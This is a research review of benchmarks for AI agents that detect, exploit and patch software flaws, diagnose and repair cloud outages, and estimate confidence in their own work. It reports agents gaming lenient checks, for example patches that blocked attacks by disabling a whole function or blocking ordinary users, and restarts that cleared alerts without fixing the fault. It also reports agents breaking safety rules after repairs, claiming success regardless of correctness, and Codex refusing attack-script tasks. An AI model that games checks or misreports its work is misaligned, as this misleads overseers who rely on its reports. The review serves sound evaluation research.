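Most of the evidence so far suggests that agents find flaws more reliably than they fix them, but *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite. It tested agents on 40 known flaws, and the agent that found the most flaws found only 5 but fixed 36. The main reason is that the agents had a description of each flaw when they fixed it, but almost no information when they searched for it. The check on their fixes was also fairly lenient. Later benchmarks that changed the information or the check ranked the stages differently.

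### Three tasks on the same flaws

The flaws come from 25 open-source systems, including curl, the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Each flaw had earned someone a bug bounty, a payment for reporting it. The rewards for reporting went up to $30,485, and the rewards for fixing averaged about a quarter as much as those for reporting. By contrast, DARPA's competition gave three times as many points for a patch as for a proof. The researchers set up each system with its servers and databases running so agents could attack it.

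| Task | What the agent receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The code and a running copy of the system | An attack script that works on the vulnerable version and fails on the repaired one |
| Exploit | The same, plus the full bounty report and the script that will judge the attack | An attack that passes the judging script |
| Patch | The code and the reported flaw | The known attack fails, and the program still passes its tests and health checks |

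Each agent had up to three attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. Three of the agents were commercial coding tools. The other five used the same simple custom program with different models.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
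| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom, o3 | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Every agent's patch rate was at least 35 percentage points higher than its detection rate. The final version of the paper, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, adds two more models in the custom program. The lowest patch rate falls to 25%, but the top results stay the same.

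The program around the model made a large difference. With o3, Codex patched 90% of the flaws and the custom program patched 35%. Codex has a dedicated editing tool that checks whether a change is valid before applying it. The custom agents edited files through general commands, and one spent many turns trying to apply its own patch. The custom agents were also limited to 50 model calls. But Codex refused 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini, apparently because requests for attack scripts looked harmful. These refusals probably lowered its scores for detecting and exploiting.

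### One bounty through all three tasks

Lunary, a toolkit for building chatbots, keeps each organisation's projects separate. But its server did not check that a project belonged to the user's organisation before deleting it, so anyone with an account could delete another organisation's project. The bounty was $1,080 for the report and $225 for the fix.

In the standard Detect task, the agent has to find a serious flaw somewhere in Lunary's 71,000 lines of code. The successful script that Zhang, Ji and colleagues print came from an easier version, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet also received the category of weakness and the title of the bounty report, "idor bug to delete any org project". ("IDOR" means that a program accepts the ID of someone else's data without checking permission.) The title identifies the faulty function, so the agent had little left to search for. Claude's script logged in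 as two users from different organisations and used the first user's login to delete the second user's project. It then listed the second user's projects again to confirm the deletion.

For the Exploit task, GPT-4.1 had the whole report and wrote a much shorter script that logged in as one user and sent a single request to delete the other user's project.

For the Patch task, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed one line. The original database command deleted any project with a matching ID, and the new one also required a matching organisation. The attack then failed, and Lunary passed its four checks. All eight agents stopped this attack, but two broke something else and failed one of the four checks.

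Gemini's patch stops people from deleting another organisation's project, but the server still replies that the request succeeded. The checks allowed this, but a tester who looked only at the reply would think the flaw was still open. Claude's script would have avoided this mistake because it checked whether the project still existed.

### Why patching came out ahead

The researchers tested the effect of information by adding hints to the Detect task while keeping the agents and flaws the same. With no hints, the eight agents together detected flaws worth $9,700 in bounties. When they were given the category of weakness, that rose to $18,705. Only Codex with o3 scored reliably above zero without hints, but all eight agents did when they had both the category and the title. With the full report, the task became the Exploit task, and success rates rose to between 32.5% and 67.5%.

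A successful detection also required a working attack, so the 12.5% rate measures both finding a flaw and proving it. Codex with o3 could exploit only 47.5% of the flaws when it had the full report, so its detection rate would probably have been near that level even if it had found every flaw.

The scoring also widened the gap. An agent that found a real flaw missing from the benchmark's list would usually get no credit, so the detection rates are probably too low. The patch rates are probably too high, because a patch only had to stop the known attack and pass the available tests. Scikit-learn had 10,572 of these tests, while the image library GluonCV had one.

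Across the eight agents, 261 patches stopped the attack, of which 203 passed the tests and 58 failed. One that failed, for the machine-learning framework PyTorch Lightning, closed an unsafe way of loading data but failed seven tests of the program's core functions. The researchers acknowledge that patches that passed may still leave part of a flaw open, as many did in PatchBench.

Still, weak checks can't explain the whole result. The best agent on PatchBench had an error rate of roughly 40%. If the same share of the 36 passing patches from Codex with o3 were wrong, about 22 would still be correct, more than four times the number of flaws it detected. The information the agents received probably matters more here than the leniency of the checks.

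### Newer benchmarks and a different order

The 12.5% detection rate is out of date. In the November 2026 test by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, the best agent both found and fixed planted flaws in 67.1% of attempts, so it must have found at least that share. In about half the tasks in Vals AI's benchmark from the same month, the agent receives the source code and the program under test, but no description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that causes a crash. The top model scored 80.4% overall, so even if it patched every flaw in the other half, it must have produced a crash in at least about 60% of these tasks. Both benchmarks narrow the search more than BountyBench did, but agents now find a much larger share of flaws than they did in 2025.

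The 90% patch rate may also not hold for other kinds of software or under stricter checks. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on the same three stages using real past attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% on detection, 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching. Patching was lowest even though the agent was given the faulty function, the type of flaw and the attacker's transactions.

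The researchers checked each patch by replaying the original attack, which had to fail, and then replaying past transactions by ordinary users, which all had to work as before. The table shows how much the second check matters.

| Agent | Detects the flaw | Patch blocks the attack | Patch blocks the attack and keeps normal use working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 23.4% |
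| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 46.8% | 21.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 32.5% | 54.3% | 19.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.9% | 57.4% | 18.1% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% | 54.0% | 7.4% |

If the researchers had only replayed the attack, all six agents would have looked better at patching than at detection. With both checks, all six look worse at patching. (GPT-5.2 may be an exception. The paper gives its patch score as 17.5% in one place and 24.5% in another, and its detection score is 17.7%.)

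In the most extreme case, Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked nearly every attack, but apparently did so by blocking ordinary users as well. During the benchmark's development, when Huang and colleagues rewarded agents only for stopping the attack, some agents added a command that cancelled every call to the faulty function.

The detection task was also easier than BountyBench's. The agent received the address of a contract that someone had already attacked. It had to name the faulty function and choose one of five types of flaw, but it didn't have to prove its answer. Detection scores may also have benefited from older attacks appearing in the models' training data. For attacks from 2025 onward, which the researchers treat as later than that data, Claude Opus 4.7 detected only 20.9% of the flaws. That is about the same as its overall patch rate of 21.3%, though patch scores also fell somewhat on recent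 attacks. The comparison between stages is rough because only 94 of the 541 contracts were suitable for the patching task.

Exploitation also ranks differently from one benchmark to another. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), which announces another smart-contract benchmark, reports that agents did best at exploitation. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on it, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI explains that an attack has an explicit goal, so an agent can keep trying until it has drained the funds. When searching for flaws, agents sometimes stopped after finding one.

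Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, got a very different result with 22 real attacks that happened after every model they tested had been released. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but the five agents in the exploitation test completed none of their 110 attempted attacks. They had no hints, and had to read the state of the blockchain, obtain the necessary tokens and make a profit. The agents in CyberChainBench knew the faulty function and the type of flaw, and had a tool that ran each attempted attack and calculated its profit. Some of them also used newer models, so the extra help may not account for the whole difference.

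Whether AI agents are strong at detection and weak at remediation therefore depends on what they know when a stage begins and how strictly someone checks their output. As in 1Password's experiment, a patch rate measured when agents are given a good description of the flaw will probably overstate how often they succeed when they have to work out the description themselves.

### Locating and correcting errors in reasoning

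Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had already seen a similar pattern in written reasoning. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, they gave language models chains of reasoning that contained logical mistakes. The models generally struggled to find the mistakes, even unambiguous ones. When the researchers told the models where the mistake was and had them retry from that point, performance improved on all five reasoning tasks.

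The result helped explain why asking a model to correct its own reasoning often made its answers worse. A model that can't tell which step is wrong may replace a correct step. The models in Tyen and colleagues' experiment could correct an error but needed someone else to locate it.

Two years later, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models still did poorly at locating the mistake in a student's solution to a maths problem, even when they had a correct solution to compare it with. A correct solution may follow a different route from the student's, so the model still has to work out where the student went wrong. Both studies used models that are now old, so neither is good evidence of how well current models locate errors.

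Patching agents face a similar difficulty when, as in PatchBench, a crash report shows where the program failed but not where the mistake is.

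## Cloud outages: detecting a fault, locating it and repairing it

Cloud services, too, often fail in one place because of a mistake in another. A large online service consists of many small programs that call one another, so when one breaks, the errors may appear in the programs that depend on it. Engineers who keep such services running call their work site reliability engineering, and several companies now sell agents for it.

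Tests of these agents don't show success falling steadily from stage to stage. In some tests, agents repaired faults about as often as they diagnosed them, partly because a repair can restore a service even when the diagnosis is wrong. Agents appear to be much worse at repair when they have little time or must commit to a single repair without seeing its effect.

### One fault through four stages

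*AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) introduced a Microsoft benchmark that deliberately breaks running services. One of its test services is a social network made of 28 small programs. Kubernetes, the standard software for running such programs, forwards each message to a numbered port on the program that should receive it. For one fault, the benchmark changes the port number Kubernetes uses for a program called user-service, so messages arrive at a port where nothing is listening. Meanwhile, simulated users send the site 100 requests a second.

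The agent first has to detect a problem, for example from a rise in failed requests. It then has to locate the fault, and AIOpsLab accepts only the answer "user-service". Error messages can point to the wrong program. In another of the benchmark's faults, a database withdraws an access right, but the errors appear in the logs of the program that queries it.

Diagnosis means explaining why user-service fails. In this case the cause is a wrong port number in its settings, not a bug in its code. The agent repairs the fault by changing the port number back, and requests go through again. Restarting user-service would not help, because Kubernetes would still forward requests to the wrong port.

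This repair takes effect on the live service as soon as the agent enters the command, whereas a code patch can wait for tests and a reviewer. If the agent blames the wrong program and changes its settings, it may cause a second outage. AIOpsLab therefore checks the whole system after a repair, not only the program where it introduced the fault.

Repair also doesn't have to wait for a diagnosis. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent built for this work, notes that engineers usually restore the service first and analyse the cause later. If a machine is faulty, they can move its work to a healthy one without knowing which part has failed.

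### Results from autumn 2026

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten recent models on 20 tasks, with faults in a workplace chat system, an online shop and a business-management program. Agents had an hour for each repair. To pass an automatic check, the service had to run normally under fresh traffic for three minutes, and the repair had to survive a restart or a repeat of the event that triggered the fault, without damaging data or changing anything the task had put off limits.

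GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 64% of attempts at its second-highest reasoning setting. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59%, compared with 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 44% for Claude Fable 5.1. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

Agents often failed even when they found the right repair. They took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes and carried out every step of the reference repair in 55% of attempts, but only 59% of those attempts passed.

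In about half of the failures that followed a complete repair, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. A queue of delayed work might still have been draining, or the agent might still have had to clean up duplicate records left by the fault. Code patches seldom raise this problem, because fixing code doesn't usually involve repairing the damage it has already done.

In most of the other failures, the agent broke a safety rule, often by making further changes to a system it had already repaired. For example, some agents corrected a limit on database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum. Agents that left the system alone after a complete repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that changed something else.

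Fu and colleagues cite a separate benchmark on live databases, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of cases and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

Repair rates were lower still in a test of continuous operation. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. In each two-minute cycle, the agent had just under two minutes to read the alerts, group related ones and act. The best agent linked 78% of the faults to at least one of their alerts and located 49%, but it repaired only 1.7%. The highest repair rate of any system was 2.4%, achieved by a fixed set of rules without a language model.

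Much of this drop may reflect slowness more than unreliability. Each fault lasted 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removed it, and the median time for a successful repair was between 7 and 13 minutes, depending on the agent. In one run, Claude Code identified the program that had received a faulty update, but it tried two useless configuration changes and a third change that the benchmark blocked before it restored the old version. By then the fault had only two minutes left, too little time for the repair to take effect.

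One agent handled 17% of faults from start to finish when it faced five per run, but none in the full test. The shorter runs differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not fully explain the gap. Tian and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which were not the strongest models available.

### Repairs after a wrong diagnosis

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) has agents diagnose and repair the same fault in a single run, so it can measure how one stage affects the other. Its 90 problems include hardware faults and cases with several faults at once. The agent submits a written diagnosis, receives no feedback on it, and then tries to repair the system.

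A language model grades each diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the diagnosis names the faulty component and the incorrect setting. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdict matched a human expert's 95% of the time. A repair succeeds if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

| Agent | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Repair rate after a correct diagnosis | Repair rate after a wrong diagnosis |
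|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 84% | 54% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 89% | 62% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 76% | 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 68% | 22% |

Stratus is the agent that Chen, Pan and colleagues built, and several of them also worked on SREGym.

Only Codex repaired fewer faults than it diagnosed. By these figures, between 16% and 32% of each agent's successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis.

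Some of these agents recognised a symptom and applied a common remedy without understanding the cause. Others noticed that the failure persisted and tried a new explanation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Stratus made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. So it may sometimes have found the true cause after submitting the wrong one, but SREGym doesn't grade a second diagnosis.

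Repairs were 28 to 46 percentage points more likely to succeed when the diagnosis was correct. The diagnosis may not account for all of that difference, since faults that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to repair.

Clark and colleagues repeated the test with brief, unrelated disturbances in the background. Every agent diagnosed fewer faults, but the repair rate fell sharply only for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 78.5% to 61.1%. Agents tended to blame the first plausible problem they saw. When the real fault was a missing setting in an online shop's front end, neither Stratus nor Claude Code examined the front end in any run. Stratus instead raised another program's memory limit, which did not fix the fault.

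The agents also had trouble with causes outside the application. When a failing disk produced read errors, the agents did not identify the hardware as the cause in any of nine runs. They blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's error handling.

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) found that the opposite mistake, a wrong repair after a correct diagnosis, was common. Various systems had to diagnose each of 302 incidents recorded in an online shop and choose a repair. The strongest language models, which also had a retrieval system, named the faulty program 91.4% to 99.7% of the time but chose a valid repair only 36.8% to 60.3% of the time. Even when systems correctly identified both the program and the type of fault, they chose an invalid repair in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases. For example, a system might restart a program when the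 fault was in the service that looks up network addresses.

This gap is much larger than SREGym's, probably in part because SREGym's agents could make a change, see whether the service recovered and try something else. Qi, Luan and colleagues graded a single proposed repair against a list of valid ones. An overseer who approves each repair before it runs also has to judge a single proposal, so SREGym's repair rates may overstate how many of an agent's first proposals deserve approval.

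### Results from 2024 and early 2025

The earlier benchmarks tested agents on GPT-4 and similar models, so their scores are now out of date. Microsoft's *Leaderboard* for AIOpsLab lists the first five agents in the table below. The Stratus figures come from Chen, Pan and colleagues.

| Agent | Detection | Location | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpsAgent, GPT-4 | 100% | 60% | 83% | 67% |
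| Flash, GPT-4 | 100% | 46% | 36% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 58% | 35% | 30% |
| ReAct, GPT-4 | 77% | 54% | 45% | 36% |
| GPT-4 with a command line | 69% | 62% | 41% | 27% |
| Stratus, GPT-4o | 91% | 51% | 35% | 69% |

Detection was the easiest stage for every agent. The order of the other stages varied, and Flash and Stratus did better at repair than at diagnosis. AIOpsLab scored each stage as a separate problem, so the rates are not conditional on success at an earlier stage. They also rest on few problems. Stratus, for example, attempted 26 diagnoses and 13 repairs. In the same test, Flash with GPT-4o detected only 59% of faults, far below its leaderboard score, so small differences in the table mean little.

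IBM's ITBench covers similar faults. According to Chen, Pan and colleagues, IBM's agent, using GPT-4o, repaired 9.2% of the benchmark's problems, while Stratus repaired nine of 18 (50%). But in eight ITBench problems, Stratus restarted the failing programs one by one, and the fault disappeared because the benchmark's fault injector did not recognise the restarted copies. Most of Stratus's score may therefore come from restarts. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that restarting might not fix a real fault such as a wrong setting, which would still be there afterwards.

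### When recovery hides the cause

Restarts could pass ITBench because of what it accepts as a repair. Fu and colleagues compare the rules of several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What counts as a successful repair |
|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | Every program is running afterwards |
| ITBench | The alert has cleared |
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the system is healthy |
| Incident-Arena | The service stays healthy under new traffic, the repair lasts, and nothing off limits has changed |

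The cause of an outage may remain after the alert clears, just as a bug may remain in a patched program after the proof of concept stops crashing it. Unlike merely stopping the crash, clearing the alert may still be worthwhile, because a restart that ends an outage lets users work again while engineers look for the cause. But if the team closes the incident before finding it, the fault may return.

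Repairs that did not last were one of the most common problems in Incident-Arena. In 782 failed attempts, the agent's change was in place when the agent declared the job done, but it did not survive a restart or the next trigger. A check at the moment of recovery would have missed these failures.

Some outages continue after their original cause has gone. In one SREGym problem, programs wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retry up to 30 times. A brief slowdown makes them all retry at once, and the retries keep the service overloaded after the slowdown ends. Agents generally found the bad retry setting, but almost none noticed the limit on computing resources that had left the service vulnerable. Some still ended the outage by correcting the setting and restarting the affected programs. However, a team that didn't know about the limit might leave it in place, and the next surge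 could overload the service again.

An agent can also reach a correct diagnosis with gaps in its evidence or reasoning. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) grades both the cause an agent names and the evidence it gathers. Fu and colleagues report that the agents identified the cause with 76% accuracy but scored only 38% on a measure of whether their evidence was complete. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of 5,000 diagnostic runs, found that agents often located the fault without correctly tracing how it spread between programs. Engineers may accept the faulty steps in such a diagnosis because its conclusion is right.

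### Undoing a bad repair

Stratus treats each repair as a reversible trial. It records the state of the system, then runs up to 20 commands. Afterwards it calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. Stratus undoes the changes if the score has risen and keeps them otherwise. In one illustration, the agent installs a faulty version of a program and the severity rises from 15 to 30, so Stratus restores the old version and the severity returns to 15.

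Stratus lets only one agent change the system at a time. It blocks irreversible actions or replaces them with reversible ones, for instance by moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

Stratus solved nine of AIOpsLab's 13 repair problems with its full method, which undoes a failed attempt before retrying. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, because a failed repair often left the system in a worse state for the next attempt. With only one attempt, it solved two. The sample is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop from nine to three.

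Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that severity between attempts never exceeds its starting level if every undo works perfectly. However, users can still suffer during an attempt, and a perfect undo is hard to achieve when a program has already affected something outside the system. Because the score depends on alerts and visible health, Stratus would also keep a restart that silenced an alert without fixing the fault.

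An agent that tries to repair an outage can make it worse. Tian and colleagues compared the disruption to users in each test with a run in which nobody intervened. Users were worse off in 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, although two of those differences were about 3% or less. In the worst case, an agent running on Kimi K2.5 increased the disruption by about half, while the same agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna reduced it by 6%.

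### Which stages operators hand over

One company let an agent diagnose faults but not repair them. *ARGUS* (2026) describes the assistant, which its developers designed and evaluated with an industrial partner. It can read logs, performance measurements, messaging data and the state of the Kubernetes system, but can't change them. It posts its diagnosis in the Slack channel where engineers are already discussing the incident. The developers recommend making the diagnosis thorough first, and they treat even the ability to propose commands as a separate function that someone has to authorise.

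A wrong diagnosis from such an assistant can waste an engineer's time or lead to a bad repair, but the assistant can't cause an outage by itself. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends giving an agent more authority only after tests at the new level of authority show that it can restore service with acceptable side effects. By that standard, a high diagnosis score would not justify letting an agent make repairs. Clark and colleagues say a high repair score on SREGym would not be enough either. Their largest test application has about 40 programs, while some companies run thousands.

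## How confident agents are about each stage of their own work

An overseer who can't test every stage might ask the agent how sure it is of each one. If the agent were less confident at the stages where it made more mistakes, she would know where to check. No study has compared an agent's confidence across the stages of one pipeline, but experiments on whole tasks, single steps and different kinds of work suggest confidence is a poor guide. It is usually much too high, and often barely higher for good work than for bad.

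### Calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from actual results. An evaluator sorts N outputs into groups by stated confidence, usually ten groups, and calculates:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

For each group, n is the number of outputs, a is the share that were right, and c is the average stated confidence. An agent that always states 100% confidence and is right 20% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.8.

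The Brier score needs no groups:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability that one output is right, and y is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better on both measures.

An agent can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when its confidence doesn't show which outputs are wrong. For example, an agent that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every output has an ECE of zero. To be useful for finding errors, confidence also needs discrimination, which means it is higher for right outputs than for wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random right output has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

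In an extreme example from *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, worked through simulated household tasks and estimated its chance of success after each step. It tended to be more confident in the runs that failed (AUROC 0.293). The researchers then adjusted its estimates to match how often it had succeeded, which made them almost perfectly calibrated (error below 0.001). But nearly every adjusted estimate was about 11%, so the estimates identified failures no better than chance.

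### Opposite errors that cancel out

Suppose an agent reports 100 flaws and writes 100 patches, stating 80% confidence in each one. It is right about 95 of the flaws and 65 of the patches.

| Outputs | Stated confidence | Actually right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw reports | 80% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Patches | 80% | 65% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Both together | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |

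The agent's average confidence exactly matches its success rate across the two stages combined, but it is 15 points too low in detection and 15 points too high in remediation. An overseer with time to check 40 outputs has no reason to prefer one over another, so she picks at random and finds about 8 errors. If she knew the success rate of each stage, she would check 40 patches and find about 14 errors.

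Pooling can also make discrimination look better than it is. If the agent claimed 95% confidence in every flaw report and 65% in every patch, its pooled AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.73. Within each stage it would still be 0.5, so the overseer would know to check the patches but couldn't tell which ones were more likely to be wrong.

Lin, Lan and colleagues observed errors cancelling in a real agent, which ran on Qwen2.5-32B and looked up answers to 300 questions, taking up to six steps on each. At each step, it estimated the chance that its final answer would be right. Its estimates were on average 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, yet the expected calibration error (ECE) across all steps combined was only 0.125. A single adjustment fitted to all the steps reduced the ECE to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

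The steps in this experiment are not stages with separate jobs. Only 15 of the 300 runs reached the sixth step, and two of those succeeded, so much of the error at late steps may mean that the agent didn't lower its estimate enough when a question proved difficult. The errors also don't always cancel out, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step on the same questions.

Multiplying an agent's estimates for separate stages, like multiplying stand-alone success rates, assumes that the stages succeed or fail independently. The result can therefore be wrong even if each estimate is well calibrated. In an example by Lin, Lan and colleagues, an agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of success for each of two steps, which suggests a 25% chance that both succeed. The true chance may be 50% if both steps depend on the same thing, such as whether the agent has understood the program, or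 zero if one step succeeds only when the other fails.

### Estimates before, during and after a task

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of agents' confidence in their own work. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the attempt. It saw only the task description and existing code beforehand, the work so far during the attempt, and the finished patch afterwards. It could read and search the code but not run it.

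| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate in the table is far too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or more.

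Seeing the finished patch didn't help the agents tell success from failure. AUROC fell from 0.62 before the attempt to 0.58 afterwards for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. These drops could be due to chance, but all three go against the idea that more information improves the estimate. In one task, for the web browser qutebrowser, the agent initially gave a 45% chance of success because the patch would need the exact name of an obscure setting. After reading a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch draws the agent's attention to how reasonable the code looks and away from how hard the task is.

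Agents usually became less confident as they worked. From the one-quarter point to the three-quarter point of a task, the average estimated chance of success fell from 67% to 47% for GPT and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. GPT's calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, stayed at 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. An overseer who stepped in whenever confidence dropped would therefore interrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

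Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. In one task, a patch for the book catalogue OpenLibrary added a new identifier to the list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch, which also failed, an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would still leave the identifier out of the reply, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

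The instruction lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, and roughly doubled the cost of a review to $0.52. However, GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad patches. Rescaling the ordinary estimates instead lowered the error to 0.01, though it couldn't improve their ranking. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for bad patches and 5 for good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. That difference would help an overseer choose what to check, but with so few successful tasks, it may be due to chance.

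Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten older models, after every tool call on a different set of software tasks, to estimate their chance of success. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues found for Claude. The prompts may explain the difference, because Kaddour and colleagues told the estimating agent to look for signs of confusion. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after finishing than at the first step.

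Experience of failure helped some models. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, a model could accept or decline each of a series of small programming jobs, about half of which it could do. It gained a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. After a few jobs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about half, but GPT-4.1 continued to accept nearly as many as before. Sonnet had mostly become more cautious rather than better at recognising which jobs it could do.

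### Newer models

Kaddour and colleagues' models are several generations old. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It treats predictability as one part of reliability and measures it with ECE, AUROC and the Brier score. Each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task.

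Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, which requires web research and work with files. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse at it than earlier ones. A newer agent may therefore give a more accurate idea of how often it fails without helping anyone identify which tasks it failed.

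Errors in a benchmark can distort these results. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 τ-bench tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Agents looked better calibrated on these than on the full set, because an agent that is confident and right appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong. A test that accepts bad patches has the opposite effect and can make an overconfident agent look well calibrated.

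### Confidence in different kinds of work

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) comes closest to comparing stages. Three models wrote short Python programs for 100 security-sensitive tasks, then separately estimated how likely each program was to work and how likely it was to be secure. In a second test, the models wrote patches for known flaws in larger projects and estimated whether the patches were secure. The table gives the approximate calibration errors.

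| Model | "It works" | "It is secure" | "The patch is secure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.73 |

All three models were better calibrated about security than about whether the code worked, largely because their confidence in its security was lower. On average, GPT-4o-mini was about 92% confident that its code worked and 54% confident that it was secure. Asking only whether the code was good would have hidden this difference, and Siddiq and colleagues recommend asking the two questions separately.

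Confidence was much less reliable for patches. For GPT-4o-mini, 83% of patches were insecure even though the model had put the chance that they were secure at 80% or higher. Much of the extra error came from patches that did not compile, which an overseer could discover without asking the model. The exact figures are uncertain because patch errors elsewhere in the paper range from 0.60 to 0.89. The scoring also counted broken code as insecure, although the security question about the Python programs had told the models to assume the code worked. The models were older and mostly small, and they worked on different programs in the two tests, so the experiment can't show how confidence changes between finding a flaw and fixing it.

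Feedback from tools may explain some of the differences between kinds of work. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that searching the web made agents more overconfident, while running code made them less so. Search results can be wrong or ambiguous, but a program either runs or produces an error. Work that produces no errors can still be wrong, though. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), agents carried out tasks in business software and almost always reported success, whether or not they had done them correctly. The software rejected badly formed commands but did not flag decisions that broke company policy.

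If feedback matters this much, agents should be better calibrated about proofs of concept than about patches, because a bad proof is easier to notice. They should also do poorly at rating severity, as Claude did in Anthropic's disclosure programme, because they get no feedback from tools on how serious a flaw is. Nobody has tested this explanation across the stages of a pipeline.

### Claims of success and admissions of failure

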